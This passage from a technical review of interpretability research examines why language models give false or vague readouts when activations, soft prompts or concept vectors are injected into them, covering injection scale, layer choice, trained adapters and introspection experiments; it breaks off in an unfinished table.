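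That conclusion is about telling the two kinds of vector apart, and length still affects how well the model performs. In Gemma-2-2B, where the average token embedding has a length of 80.7, Kielian and colleagues fixed all lengths in the connecting layer at 1, and the error rate rose from 3.24 to 7.30 percent. In Qwen2.5, a length of 1 is almost exactly the natural length, but fixing it there still raised the error rate from 4.33 to 5.61 percent. Letting the layer learn one common length brought the rate back to 4.30 percent. Natural length was therefore the wrong target for Qwen2.5, as it was for the NLA verbalizers.

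Transcription is also fairly close to self-interpretation. The model receives vectors that point away from every token and produces text about their content that anyone can check, with about 97 percent of the words correct. So an unfamiliar input direction is not enough by itself to make a model write false text. Transcription is easier, though, because a spoken word covers many audio frames, while a typical readout has to rely on one activation.

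Moving the vectors closer to real tokens can even make transcription worse. Kielian and colleagues tried to transfer the speech vectors made for Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-3-4B, using a linear map fitted to the tokens the two models share. In one version, the mapped vectors were about as similar to their nearest tokens as real tokens are, but Gemma-3-4B could not use them. Its error rate was 273 percent, which can exceed 100 because extra words count as errors. The vectors it transcribes well are far from the tokens. So at least for speech, closeness to natural inputs is neither necessary nor sufficient for the model to use a vector.

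### When the model is asked what the vectors mean

Soft prompts do much worse when the model is asked about the vectors themselves. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (September 2026), researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Apple trained one to three vectors to help a vision-language model find objects in specialized images, such as aerial photographs. Training on ten example images raised the average detection score from 10.8 to 14.2 out of 100. The vectors began as copies of the embedding for a space character. When the researchers asked the model directly what the trained vectors meant, it mostly named the nearest text token, which was usually still the space.

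Asking in the context of an image also failed, because the vectors pushed the model to list detected objects instead of giving an explanation. The researchers then showed the model each training image with the learned vectors in their usual place and asked it to describe the objects before locating them. They condensed these descriptions into one written instruction and gave it to the original model without the learned vectors.

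The written instruction scored 12.5, as good as the best method that searches for written prompts directly. When the researchers ran the same procedure without the soft prompt, it scored 12.2. The learned vectors added only 0.3 points, helping on ten of the twenty image collections and hurting on the other ten. The gain on aerial images was 4.1 points, so the descriptions may have picked up something real there. Without the control, it would have been easy to credit the soft prompt with a description that the model could produce from the images alone.

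In a cleaner experiment from the same study, the researchers trained ten vectors to make a small model add or multiply the numbers that followed, with no written instruction. The model gave the exact answer in 86 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the task. When asked to elaborate on the vectors alone, it produced fragments of Hebrew, Greek and other scripts. When two numbers followed the vectors, as in training, it often described the task correctly. For example, it asked for the sum of 53 and 93 when given the vectors trained for addition, and wrote "Multiply 53 by 93" when given those trained for multiplication.

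The vectors for adding single digits produced a false readout. They gave the right answer 96 percent of the time, but when the researchers asked the model what the task was, it most often described it as completing a sequence. This happened even though the model could clearly process the vectors, and they were in the kind of context they came from. The vectors were also not very far from a real token. In all four versions of the task, the nearest token was the same rare musical symbol, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8.

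A model can thus use a vector well but describe it badly. A soft prompt is trained to change the output in the way the task requires, and nothing in that training rewards the model for accurately describing what the vector does or represents. Good task performance therefore doesn't make a readout trustworthy, and a bad readout doesn't show that the vector disrupted the model.

### The same instruction in two positions

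If unfamiliar vectors cause bad descriptions, vectors that the model processes more naturally should be easier to describe. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026), a study on a researcher's own website, comes close to testing this. The researcher trained four vectors to make Gemma 3 4B respond as if someone had told it "Be concise." In one version the vectors came before the user's message, as usual, and in the other they filled the gap in short phrases such as "Be ___" or "You should ___". Another pair of prompts imitated a dramatic literary style that the researcher had produced by steering the model's activations.

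The study measured what fraction of the way each soft prompt moved the model from its unprompted behavior to the target behavior. It also tested how well a sparse autoencoder could reconstruct the resulting activations at layer 17. Because the autoencoder was trained on ordinary text, a large reconstruction error suggests that an activation is unlike those ordinary text produces.

| Target | Position of the vectors | Difference removed | SAE error at layer 17 | Example description |
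|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise answers | before the message | 97% | about 50 times the baseline | "Rewrite." |
| Concise answers | inside a phrase | 99% | near the baseline | "Be concise." |
| Literary style | before the message | 76% | 0.209 | "Re-write." |
| Literary style | inside a phrase | 66% | 0.053 | "Emulate J.G. Ballard." |

For concise answers, both soft prompts work almost equally well, but the model correctly describes only the more natural one. This is probably the best soft-prompt evidence for the off-distribution hypothesis. It also locates the problem in the middle of the network, whereas the nearest-token measurements locate it at the input. The activation in the middle of the network is what became more natural here, and an input vector that matches no word may still produce a fairly ordinary activation there.

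But a phrase like "Be ___" both brings the activations closer to natural ones and trains the vectors to act as a word the model can refer to. A third target, answering in Spanish, suggests that the second effect matters too. Its vectors produced much more natural activations even when they came before the message, yet every description the model gave of them was in Spanish. As in the image study, the vectors still had their trained effect while the model was supposed to be describing them. When the vectors were placed in the phrases, the model answered in English that the instruction was to speak Spanish.

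More natural activations didn't prevent invention either. For the literary style, the prompts inside phrases also led the model to produce "Become a conduit for the voice of Iaeb Jagthos", naming a writer who doesn't seem to exist, even though the SAE error was only about a quarter of what it had been. The study covered only three targets and one model, so we can't tell from it how common this is.

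### Soft prompts are optimized and activations are not

The main weakness of this comparison is that soft prompts come from a search for vectors that work in one particular model. Nordby describes them as optimized to exploit the model's machinery as much as possible. A raw saved activation has not been adjusted to suit the layer that receives it, so the success of soft prompts may be a poor guide to what happens when a researcher injects one.

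The speech experiments support this objection. All of the successful connections came from training through the language model that received the vectors. Kielian and colleagues also tried 113 configurations that had not been trained on audio, and none of their 628,167 transcripts had an error rate below 50 percent. Even small departures from the training conditions could raise the error rate sharply. One map from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-3-4B had an error rate of 3.22 percent on the speech vectors it was trained on, but 40.49 percent on vectors from a second connecting layer that was trained for the same speech encoder with a different optimizer. So training can produce vectors that these models can use despite being far from any token, but this doesn't show that the models tolerate unfamiliar input in general.

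The same study includes one partial exception. Kielian and colleagues replaced most of Gemma-3-4B's token embeddings with embeddings from another model, Qwen3-4B. They computed the linear map between the two from shared tokens and adjusted the vectors' overall length, without any training through Gemma. On a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question, Gemma scored 77.5 percent, compared with 78.7 percent before the replacement. A vector can therefore be useful to a model without being optimized for that model's output, if it is close enough to the model's usual inputs.

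It is hard to judge from the outside whether mapped vectors are close enough for the model to use. A second map, restricted to something like a rotation, also placed nearly 98 percent of held-out tokens nearest to their correct counterparts, so both maps would have passed a nearest-token check. With the second map, however, the model scored 53.9 percent, barely above chance.

An activation is probably somewhere between these cases. It is less foreign than an audio frame because it comes from the same model, whose later layers use it in ordinary processing. But an explainer receives it at a different depth and in a different context.

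Optimization also weakens the comparison in the other direction, because the search itself may make soft prompts hard to describe. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) searched for sequences of real tokens that would make a model respond as it does to a given written prompt. The results were often garbled strings of word fragments from several languages, but they reproduced the original's effect more closely than a readable paraphrase by GPT-4. Every input vector was a real token embedding, so a search can produce unreadable prompts even when no individual vector is off-distribution, though the combination of tokens may be. A raw activation is not the product of such a search, so it could be easier to describe than a soft prompt.

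*Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (2024) runs a soft prompt through the model, then injects the resulting activations into a second prompt that asks for a description of the task, as in Patchscopes. Across five tasks, the descriptions were often accurate, and generally more so when the soft prompt performed better. This suggests that a vector the model uses well is also somewhat easier to describe.

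However, the accuracy depends heavily on which layer the activation comes from and which layer it is injected into. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) found that most combinations of source and target layer give complete nonsense, so the method has to search through all of them, which means 1,024 combinations for a model with 32 layers. If researchers choose the best combination by comparing descriptions with a task they already know, the method will look more reliable than it would for an activation whose meaning is unknown. Adapters trained to make activations readable avoid the search by optimizing the injected vector for the explainer, which makes the vector more like a soft prompt.

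## What happens when the length and place of the injection are varied

Length and place are the easiest mismatches to test, because a researcher can change them without training anything. The length of the injected vector greatly affects the quality of the readouts, but the best length is often far from that of the vectors that normally occur at that position. If unfamiliar length caused false readouts, the best length should be close to the normal one.

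### Why length matters although each layer normalizes its input

Each block takes a rescaled copy of the residual stream as input but adds its output to the unscaled stream. The same update therefore changes the direction of a short vector much more than that of a long one.

Write the injected vector as αv, where v has length 1 and α is the injection scale. Let U be the sum of everything that later layers add at the placeholder. The stream there becomes αv + U. If U is at right angles to v, the cosine similarity between the stream and v is

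cos = α / √(α² + ‖U‖²)

Suppose, for illustration, that U has length 10. The cosine is then about 0.20 at a scale of 2, 0.95 at 30, and 0.999 at 200. Later positions read the placeholder through attention, which also works on rescaled copies, so what they receive depends only on the stream's direction. At a scale of 2, the stream at a late layer would mostly contain what earlier layers had written at the placeholder. At 200, it would contain v almost unchanged, without the processing that a vector at that depth has normally gone through.

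In a real model, U also depends on α, because changing α changes the direction that every block after the first receives, and U need not be at right angles to v. So the formula can't predict the best scale, but it suggests two ways an injection can fail. If the vector is too short, the model's own additions outweigh it, and the readout comes mostly from the prompt and the explainer's prior. If it is too long, the layers can't change it into the kind of activation they normally process.

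### Contradictory at low scale, generic at high scale

*Self-explaining SAE features* reported that the quality of Gemma 2B's explanations depended heavily on the scale of the injected feature. The researchers took features from Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, and had the model explain each one at 32 scales between 0 and 200. At low scales the model gave contradictory explanations for the same feature, and at high scales it gave generic ones, for instance that the "word" is an expression that stands for some particular thing.

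The researchers suspect that at low scales the signal is too weak for the model to detect, which fits the formula. The generic answers at high scales are harder to explain. They would be true of nearly any word, so the model may have detected little more than that it was being asked about a word. The false explanations appeared when the vector was too short, while very long vectors produced vague answers. If distance from natural activations were the main cause of confabulation, one would expect very long vectors to produce false details too.

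Reading 32 explanations for every feature is impractical, so the researchers looked for a way to choose the scale automatically. Their first metric, self-similarity, is the cosine similarity between the injected feature and the activation at the last prompt token in layer 16. It measures how much of the feature has reached the position where the model starts its answer. But self-similarity keeps rising after the explanations have become generic.

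The second metric is the entropy of the model's prediction for the first word of the answer, which is low when the model is confident about that word. Entropy often has a local minimum at scales between 30 and 50, and the best explanation is frequently found there. Its lowest value overall is usually at a smaller scale, though, and sometimes at 0, so a model can be most confident when it has no information about the feature. The composite metric, a weighted difference of the two normalized metrics, placed the best scale among its top three much more often than either metric alone.

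To test the explanations, the researchers compared them with labels from Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features. GPT-3.5 wrote these labels from a few passages that strongly activate each feature. Llama 70B judged that the explanations agreed with the labels for about 51 percent of features when it saw all 32 explanations, and about 54 percent when it saw the composite metric's top three. The researchers reviewed 100 of the disagreements by hand, using a lenient and a strict standard.

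| Verdict on the 100 disagreements | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Only the self-explanation is correct | 33 | 20 |
| Only the automatic label is correct | 9 | 21 |
| Both are correct | 30 | 29 |
| Both are correct, but the right self-explanation is not in the top three | 5 | 10 |
| Both are wrong | 15 | 15 |
| The feature is hard to interpret | 8 | 5 |

The two standards differ over cases like a feature that activates almost only on the word "compile", where the model explained what compiling means without saying that the feature stands for that word. Under the lenient standard, the self-explanations were correct for 68 of the 100 features and the labels for 44. Under the strict standard, the self-explanations were correct for 59 and the labels for 60. So the 51 percent figure understates how often the model found a correct explanation, partly because the labels were weak and partly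 because Llama 70B missed agreements.

But these counts include cases where the right explanation was only one of several the model gave. A researcher studying a feature of unknown meaning would have to pick one, and the metrics can fail without warning. One feature, which seemed to concern "Sara" or "trace", had high self-similarity even though the model explained it wrongly with both prompts the researchers tried.

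A commenter on the post suggested that the placeholder "X" was another source of error at high scales, where explanations tended to be about letters of the alphabet. When they shortened the prompt and replaced the X with the tokenizer's marker for unknown text, the explanations seemed more consistent. The commenter tried only a few features and judged the results by eye. Still, the feature was injected at layer 2, so the model's processing of the X in earlier layers may well have contaminated the answers.

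### Five ways to set the length

Researchers use different formulas for the injection. In the table, v is the vector they want to interpret, h is the vector already at the placeholder, and α is a constant. The last row comes from *Superscopes* (Jacobi and Niv, 2025), which amplifies the output m of a single MLP before injecting it.

| Convention | Used in | Placeholder becomes | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
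| Raw replacement | Patchscopes, SelfIE | v | h |
| Tuned multiple | *Self-explaining SAE features* | αv | h, and the original length of v |
| Fixed length | NLAs | αv/‖v‖ | h, and all differences in length between activations |
| Norm-matched addition | activation oracles | h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖ | all differences in length between activations |
| Amplification | Jacobi and Niv | αm | h, and the stream to which the MLP added m |

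A tuned multiple preserves relative lengths if α is the same for every activation, so an activation twice as long as another is still twice as long after injection. Fixed length and norm matching remove this difference, which would lose information if the model uses length to represent something, such as how strongly a feature is present. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a few activations in Gemma-3-27B are much longer than the rest. Raw replacement would inject these at an extreme scale, and a multiple tuned on typical activations would be wrong for them.

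Norm-matched addition is the only one of the five that keeps h, but h then dilutes v. If the two are at right angles, the result has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 to each, so the placeholder's meaning is as prominent as the activation's. A trained explainer can probably learn to ignore the placeholder's meaning, because its placeholder is always the same question mark, but an untrained model has not been trained to do this.

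Karvonen and colleagues chose addition because, when they trained oracles that replaced the placeholder's vector, the activations at the placeholder positions became extremely long by the time they reached the injection layer. Their length grew by a factor of 20 with injection after the first layer and by a factor of 100,000 after the second. Training can therefore change the length at the injection site, so a length that was natural before training may not be natural afterward.

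Fraser-Taliente and colleagues set the constant α in NLAs to the scale that lets the most information through. At each candidate scale, they fine-tuned the verbalizer once on the correct summaries and once on randomly reassigned ones. They chose the scale with the largest gap between the two final losses, because the correct summaries are easier to learn than the reassigned ones only if the verbalizer can use the injected vector. Nobody has to judge which readouts look right, but the procedure needs training runs, so it doesn't help someone who uses an untrained model. The researchers call it imperfect because a very long vector also shifts the loss at the start of training. Other methods learn the scale from examples, sometimes together with a bias vector.

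### Making a vector longer can make the readout true

Jacobi and Niv started from puzzling readouts of single MLP outputs. In "Diana, Princess of Wales", the residual stream at "Wales" usually gives a sensible readout both before and after an MLP adds its output. The MLP output alone gave "Tesla, Car Company", although it had clearly changed the stream's meaning. When they amplified it, the readout was "Royalty Title of a Woman".

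The tested values of α ranged from 1 to 15. For the last token of "Red Hot Chili Peppers", the MLP output from layer 5 gave "Chemical Compound" at α = 3, "Rock band" at 9 and "Band from California" at 12. The injected vector has the same direction in all three cases, so the error at α = 3 can't have come from the direction alone.

Amplification seems to do more than restore a natural length. An MLP output is one of many additions to the stream and is usually shorter than the stream, so amplifying it could bring it closer to a natural length. But Jacobi and Niv also amplified whole activations. For the last token of "Alexander the Great", the layer-4 activation gave "Barack Obama: 44th President" at its own length and "Ancient Greek king" at three times that length. They injected vectors either at the layer they came from, where the activation already had a natural length, or at the first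 layer, where it was probably too long already. Tripling the activation made its length less natural in either case, yet the readout became correct.

These are selected examples. In the larger comparison, Jacobi and Niv tested amplified MLP outputs across seven layers and counted a readout as a success if a text-similarity model scored it at least 0.3. They looked for the value of α that worked best, while plain Patchscopes uses only α = 1, so some of the improvement may come from having more attempts. Choosing α for an unknown activation would also be hard. "Chemical Compound" and "Rock band" are both fluent, and we can reject the first only because we know the source text. Jacobi and Niv also warn that too large an α can distort the vector.

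### Strength and place in trained explainers

A trained explainer has practice with one way of injecting, so it might tolerate unnatural lengths better. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, tested this with an explainer for SAE features based on Gemma-3-27B. They inject a feature after layer 16 by norm-matched addition with an adjustable strength α:

h′ = h + α · n · v/‖v‖

Here n is the average length of the vectors at the positions that receive the injection. Meng and colleagues trained a separate explainer for each strength and measured how often its explanations agreed with filtered Neuronpedia labels. On their main set of 1,000 features, agreement was between 50.6 and 53.6 percent at every strength from 0.1 to 1, but only 18.9 percent at 0.01.

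At a strength of 0.1, the feature is only a tenth as long as the vector it is added to. If the two are at right angles, the cosine similarity between their sum and the feature is about 0.10. A trained explainer can evidently still detect the feature. The untrained model's explanations matched the labels for only 1.6 percent of features. That figure may be unfairly low, since untrained models are very sensitive to scale and Meng and colleagues didn't search for the best scale for this one.

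Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLA verbalizers are more sensitive than this explainer to the length of the injected vector, even though both are trained. The difference may be related to where the vector is injected. An NLA receives a middle-to-late activation at the embedding, so the vector must pass through many layers that were not made to process it. Meng and colleagues inject each feature at the layer it comes from, so it skips the earlier layers.

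Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that a stronger injection reduces false claims. They improved the training recipe of Karvonen and colleagues in several steps. The last step, which doubled the injection strength, raised their "hallucination" score, where higher is better, from 79 to 85 percent. The score averages four tests of whether the oracle avoids obviously unsupported details, identifies the subject of a problem, notices missing information, and predicts the numbers in a calculation. It therefore doesn't measure the share of readouts free of confabulation, and the 6-point rise could come partly from better arithmetic.

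If the injected activation is at right angles to the placeholder's own vector, doubling the injection strength makes the combined vector about 2.2 times as long as the placeholder's, up from 1.4 times. The less natural length again gave the better result. Bauer and colleagues suggest that language models tend to give all tokens roughly equal weight, and that a strong injection helps overcome this when the whole explanation depends on a single token. Because of normalization, the extra length can't directly amplify the placeholder's signal. Doubling the strength can, however, bring the combined vector's direction closer to the injected activation's, raising their cosine similarity from 0.71 to 0.89, and make it harder for later layers to change that direction.

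The gain from injection strength was small compared with the gains from other changes. On the full set of tests, where 0 means chance, better conversational training data alone raised the average score from 0.244 to 0.310, and all the changes together raised it to 0.435. Bauer and colleagues call injection strength's contribution to this average marginal.

They also tried the NLA method of replacing the token embedding. Every such run on Qwen3-8B did significantly worse than norm-matched addition after the second layer, though they did not run a formal ablation, which would change one thing at a time. They attribute the difference to the stream's direction changing sharply in the first layer and only gradually after that. A vector from the middle of the model would then fit in reasonably well after the second layer but not at the embedding.

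This is a plausible account of a layer mismatch, but the comparison changes the layer, the choice between replacement and addition, and the way of setting the length all at once. Other results suggest that the effect depends on the model and the training. *Self-explaining SAE features* reports that injecting at the embedding worked as well as injecting at layer 2 in Gemma 2B. Karvonen and colleagues used replacement at a fixed length in the first layer for their oracle based on Claude Haiku 3.5. It recovered facts about fictional people from a fine-tuned model 35 percent of the time, compared with about 14 percent for the open models. The Claude oracle also differed in other ways, including full fine-tuning instead of a small add-on to the weights, so its success shows only that early replacement can work.

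In a more controlled test, Karvonen and colleagues compared injection after the first layer with injection after the second. For Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the choice made little difference to training loss. Llama-3.3-70B had about 10 percent lower loss with injection after the second layer and did 1 to 11 percent better on three tasks. The change of direction that Bauer and colleagues describe is already complete after the first layer, so it doesn't obviously explain why the larger model does better with the later injection.

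Later layers gave worse results for SAE features. With the same amount of training data, explanations from the explainers that Meng and colleagues trained on Gemma-3-27B matched the labels for 48.1 percent of features at layer 16, 39.4 percent at layer 31, 40.3 percent at layer 40 and 24.5 percent at layer 53. Each feature was injected at the layer it came from, so a layer mismatch can't be the cause. A late injection leaves fewer layers to turn the feature into words, and fewer for training to adjust, but the features also differ between layers.

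### Asking a model whether it notices a planted concept

In self-interpretation, researchers point the model to the injected vector in the prompt and ask what it means. In related experiments, they ask the model whether anything has been injected at all. They know what they injected and when, so they can easily recognize wrong answers.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tells Claude models that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asks whether they detect one and what it is about. On some trials he adds a concept vector to the residual stream, starting just before the question and continuing throughout the answer. A trial counts as a success only if the model reports the injection before mentioning the concept, and also names the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials with the best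 settings, which were a layer roughly two-thirds of the way through the model and injection strengths of 2 and 4. The production models he tested raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

The failures depended on strength. At low strengths, Opus 4.1 usually responded that nothing had been injected. At high strengths, the concept dominated its responses, which no longer fit the question or the model's identity. With "vegetables" injected, it produced "fruits and vegetables are good for me", and at still higher strengths its text was often garbled. The SAE sweep gave similar results at low strengths but not at high ones, where Gemma 2B's output became generic. One likely reason is that Lindsey adds the vector at every new word, while an SAE feature in a placeholder stays in one position.

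Injecting a concept vector in very late layers sometimes made Opus 4.1 mention the concept without reporting an injection, or report one only after mentioning the concept. Lindsey extracts each vector from the same layer where he injects it, so comparing layers can't separate the effect of where the vector is injected from the effect of how well that layer represents the concept.

Open models gave broadly similar results. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Gemma3-27B does best with injection at layer 37 of 62 and a strength of 4. At a strength of 2, the model detected 10.8 percent of injections. After the researchers removed the direction in its activations that makes it refuse requests, it detected 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. The model had registered many of the injections it denied, so a bad report can come from how a model has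 learned to describe itself, even when it has processed the vector well enough to detect it.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, ran the largest sweep, testing 821 concepts at many layers and strengths on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Among coherent answers, Qwen's detection rate ranged from 53.9 percent at layer 30 to 3.6 percent at a late layer. Qwen named the concept most accurately at layer 70, but was right only 13.9 percent of the time there. The best layer for injection therefore depends on whether the model has to detect the vector or name the concept.

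When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" in 74.8 percent of cases. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3 percent. The other wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect something unusual without identifying it, and then give a default answer.

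The off-distribution hypothesis predicts something close to this, a fluent false report following an unusual internal state. But the content of the report seems to come from the model's prior. Lindsey found that a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals sometimes claimed to detect a thought on trials with no injection, and its most common guesses were "apple" and "elephant". The injection may prompt the model to claim to have detected something, but the model can invent an answer like "apple" without being in an unusual state.

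Injection can also produce false answers to other questions. At layer 30 and a strength of 6, Qwen said it felt as though it had hands in 29 percent of coherent trials, and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3 percent. Both rates were below its detection rate for real injections at the same setting, so a tendency to say yes doesn't explain all of its detections. But at many other layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself.

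Lederman and Mahowald also stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, before Qwen began to answer. Qwen then named the right concept far less often. Many correct names in the main experiment may therefore have come from the vector pushing the model toward the word as it wrote. Self-interpretation resembles this harder version, because the placeholder is in the prompt and nothing is injected while the explainer writes.

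The yes-or-no format is a particular problem in small models. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that injections in Llama 3.1 8B shift the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in a way that can look like detection. A fairer test injects the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asks which injection is stronger. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) uses this test too, and swaps the strengths in a second run so that a preference for one sentence cancels out. Llama did better when the strengths were further apart, but only with injections in early layers. The model can thus partly detect the strength of an injection in its own activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) gives reason for more skepticism. It found that a model couldn't reliably tell a change to its input from a change to its activations, which suggests that the model is sensitive to anything irregular.

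In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) inject a concept vector at one of ten positions and ask the model which position it was, with "none" as a further option, instead of asking a yes-or-no question. They set the strength relative to the length of the vector already there, and choose the layer and strength separately for each model. On average, Qwen3-4B found the right position in 54 percent of trials, Llama-3.1-8B in 44 percent and Gemma-3-12B in 66 percent, compared with 10 percent for random guesses among the positions.

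With random directions of the same length, the models did worse than random guessing. Lindsey similarly found that Opus 4.1 noticed random vectors only when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then in only 9 of 100 trials. A random direction is presumably at least as unnatural as a concept vector, so neither unusual length nor unfamiliarity is enough to make a model report a disturbance. The comparison by Zou and colleagues favors concept vectors, because they tuned the layer and strength on concepts and kept the 300 concepts that the models located best. Even so, both experiments suggest that a model can miss a large, unnatural change in a direction that its later layers barely use.

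## Experiments that correct the injected vector and leave the model unchanged

Fine-tuning can't show whether an explainer failed because its input was unfamiliar or because it lacked practice at describing vectors. One way to tell is to freeze the model and train only a small function that changes the vector before injection. If the readouts become accurate, the gain must come from the changed input, and the model could already describe activations.

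This reasoning has a gap, because a vector at the embedding layer can carry an instruction, as soft prompts do. A trained correction might make the activation easier to process, which would support the off-distribution hypothesis. But it might instead act as an instruction about what sort of answer to give, which would mean that the model lacked a good prompt.

### Adapters with one number or sixteen million

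Pepper and colleagues trained such functions, which they call adapters, for frozen Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. They rescale each vector h to length 1, apply the adapter, and use the result as the token embedding of the placeholder in a prompt that asks for its meaning. Their scalar affine adapter is

f(h) = αh + b

where α is a single number and b is the bias, a fixed vector that the adapter adds to every input. For Llama-3.1-8B, it has 4,097 trainable numbers. Low-rank adapters add a term UVᵀh, in which U and V are matrices with r columns, so they can treat up to r directions differently. A full-rank adapter, Wh + b, can send each direction anywhere and has 16.8 million numbers.

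The training data are vectors paired with labels. Some vectors are SAE features from Llama Scope, a public collection, and from the company Goodfire, and a language model wrote their labels. The others are topic vectors for 49,637 Wikipedia topics, made the same way as Lindsey's concept vectors. Claude wrote about 17 descriptions of each topic. Training adjusts the adapter to minimize the average negative log-probability of the label's tokens, which makes the correct label more probable.

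| Adapter for Llama-3.1-8B | Trained numbers | Loss on new SAE features | Loss on new topic vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, f(h) = h | 0 | 4.834 | 3.858 |
| Scale only, αh | 1 | 4.543 | 3.523 |
| Scale and bias, αh + b | 4,097 | 1.787 | 1.366 |
| Scale, bias and rank 64 | 528,000 | 1.619 | 1.205 |
| Full-rank, Wh + b | 16.8 million | 1.743 | 1.160 |

A loss of 4.834 means the model typically gives each token of the correct label a probability of about 0.8 percent, while a loss of 1.787 corresponds to about 17 percent.

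The best single scale achieves only about 9 percent of the total reduction in loss on SAE features, and almost none on Gemma-2-9B. So a length that is wrong by the same factor for every vector can't be the main reason the labels are improbable. Hand-tuned scales can still have large effects, because the best scale differs between vectors and one shared α can't suit them all. The loss also depends on the exact wording of the label, and changing a vector's length gives the model no information about that wording.

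### How accurate the corrected readouts are

Pepper and colleagues tested the topic adapters by having the model describe vectors for topics left out of the adapter's training data. They then used a separate text-embedding model to find the closest match to each description among about 50,000 topics. The correct topic ranked first 82.9 percent of the time with the full-rank adapter and no scale tuning, compared with 0.04 percent without an adapter. With six scales to choose from, these rates rose to 93.7 percent and about 1 percent.

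These figures understate how much the untrained model could read. On a web page about the study, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) show two readouts for Chuuk Lagoon, a ring of islands in the Pacific. Without the adapter, the model described "a small bay or inlet of the sea" partly enclosed by islands or headlands, which is roughly right but far too general to find the topic. With the adapter, it produced "Chuuk Lagoon, the site of the largest naval battle in history". This readout is much more specific and counts as a success in the search, but part of the added detail is false, since the largest naval battle is usually said to be the Battle of Leyte Gulf.

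A good label for an SAE feature predicts when the feature activates. To test this, the model writes short conversations that fit the label, and the hit rate is the share that activate the feature. Each method gets six candidate labels, and the researchers score the best one again on new conversations so that a lucky first score doesn't count. On Llama-3.3-70B, the best adapter had a hit rate of 69.7 percent. The automatic labels it was trained on scored 50.0 percent, or 60.4 percent with paraphrases as extra candidates. An adapter can do better than its training labels for the same reason that a line fitted to noisy points can be more accurate than the points themselves.

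The untrained method scored 48.1 percent, almost as high as the automatic labels, so the 70B model could describe many features without any learned correction when it had six scales to try. But most users can't tell which of the six descriptions to trust. For example, one feature of Llama-3.1-8B activates on code that responds to events. Without an adapter, the model described it as a small hill at one scale and a formal meeting at another. At a third scale, it described a device that detects and reports an event, which is closer. With an adapter, it described event-handling code at all three scales, with hit rates of 98 to 100 percent.

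Pepper and colleagues also fine-tuned the explainer on the same data, using a small add-on to its weights. The fine-tuned explainer identified 81.6 percent of topics, compared with 82.9 percent for the adapter, and had a hit rate of 62.3 percent on Goodfire features, compared with 59.2 percent for the adapter. At least on these tasks, changing the input worked nearly as well as this modest amount of fine-tuning.

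A harder test used ordinary activations instead of isolated directions. Llama-3.1-8B answers "Athens" when asked where the author of *The Republic* was born, without mentioning Plato. Pepper and colleagues took 500 such questions and produced ten readouts at each of 32 layers and 20 token positions, or 6,400 per question. The unspoken middle step, Plato in this example, appeared in at least one readout for 91.0 percent of the questions with a scale-and-bias adapter trained on topic vectors, and for 56.4 percent without it. On questions where both methods succeeded, the name appeared in 4.26 percent of readouts with the adapter and 0.38 percent without it.

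These results can't prove that the model had retrieved Plato as the middle step. The researchers kept only questions whose first step the model could answer, so the explainer could have decoded *The Republic* from the activation and then recalled its author, which would be text inversion. A linear probe, which can't recall facts this way, found 85.6 percent of the middle steps across all layers. The activations therefore probably contained the middle step in many cases, though a probe might also find Plato because *The Republic* is closely related to him. The test also counts only correct names, so it doesn't measure how often the adapter led the model to name an irrelevant person.

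### Why the largest adapter memorizes SAE features

On SAE features, the full-rank adapter reached a loss of 0.64 on its training data but 1.743 on new features, so it had memorized much of the training data. On topic vectors, it performed better than every other adapter.

Pepper and colleagues considered two differences between the datasets. Each topic has about 17 descriptions, while each SAE feature has one label. The topic vectors also have over 90 percent of their variance in about 200 dimensions, while the SAE features spread across nearly all 4,096.

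The number of labels did not cause the full-rank adapter to get worse on new SAE features. This decline began about a third of the way through the first pover the data, even though each feature had six labels. The full-rank adapter trained with only one label per topic kept improving on new topics throughout training.

The other difference is a more plausible explanation. If all inputs lie in a 200-dimensional space, only the part of W that acts on that space matters, which leaves about 0.8 million effective parameters (200 × 4,096). When inputs fill the whole space, all 16.8 million parameters are free, and the adapter can behave much like a lookup table from particular vectors to labels. However, the experiments only ruled out the number of labels as the cause. Automatic SAE labels are also noisier than descriptions of Wikipedia topics, which may encourage memorization.

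A successful correction is weaker evidence for the hypothesis when the adapter is large, because a large adapter can recognize a training vector and produce the right label without making vectors in general easier for the model to use. A scale and a bias can't do this, because they are the same for every vector.

### Two explanations for the bias

Adding the bias reduces the loss on SAE features from 4.543 to 1.787. That reduction is about 85 percent of the gap in loss between the identity and the best adapter, so Pepper and colleagues credit the bias with most of the improvement.

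One explanation is that the bias moves vectors into a region the model can interpret. SAE features and topic vectors both lack whatever natural vectors have in common, and the bias might supply a substitute. The other explanation is that the bias works like a soft prompt and leads the model to name a feature or topic in the style of the training labels. The original prompt asks what a word means, which encourages dictionary definitions like the untrained readout for Chuuk Lagoon.

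The bias certainly carries some instructions. Every training label ends with a closing quotation mark and an end-of-reply marker. Since the model is frozen, only the adapter can make it write one short phrase and stop. Pepper and colleagues also trained an adapter on labels in capital letters, then multiplied the input vector by different factors while leaving the bias unchanged.

| Input scale | Readouts in capitals | Hit rate |
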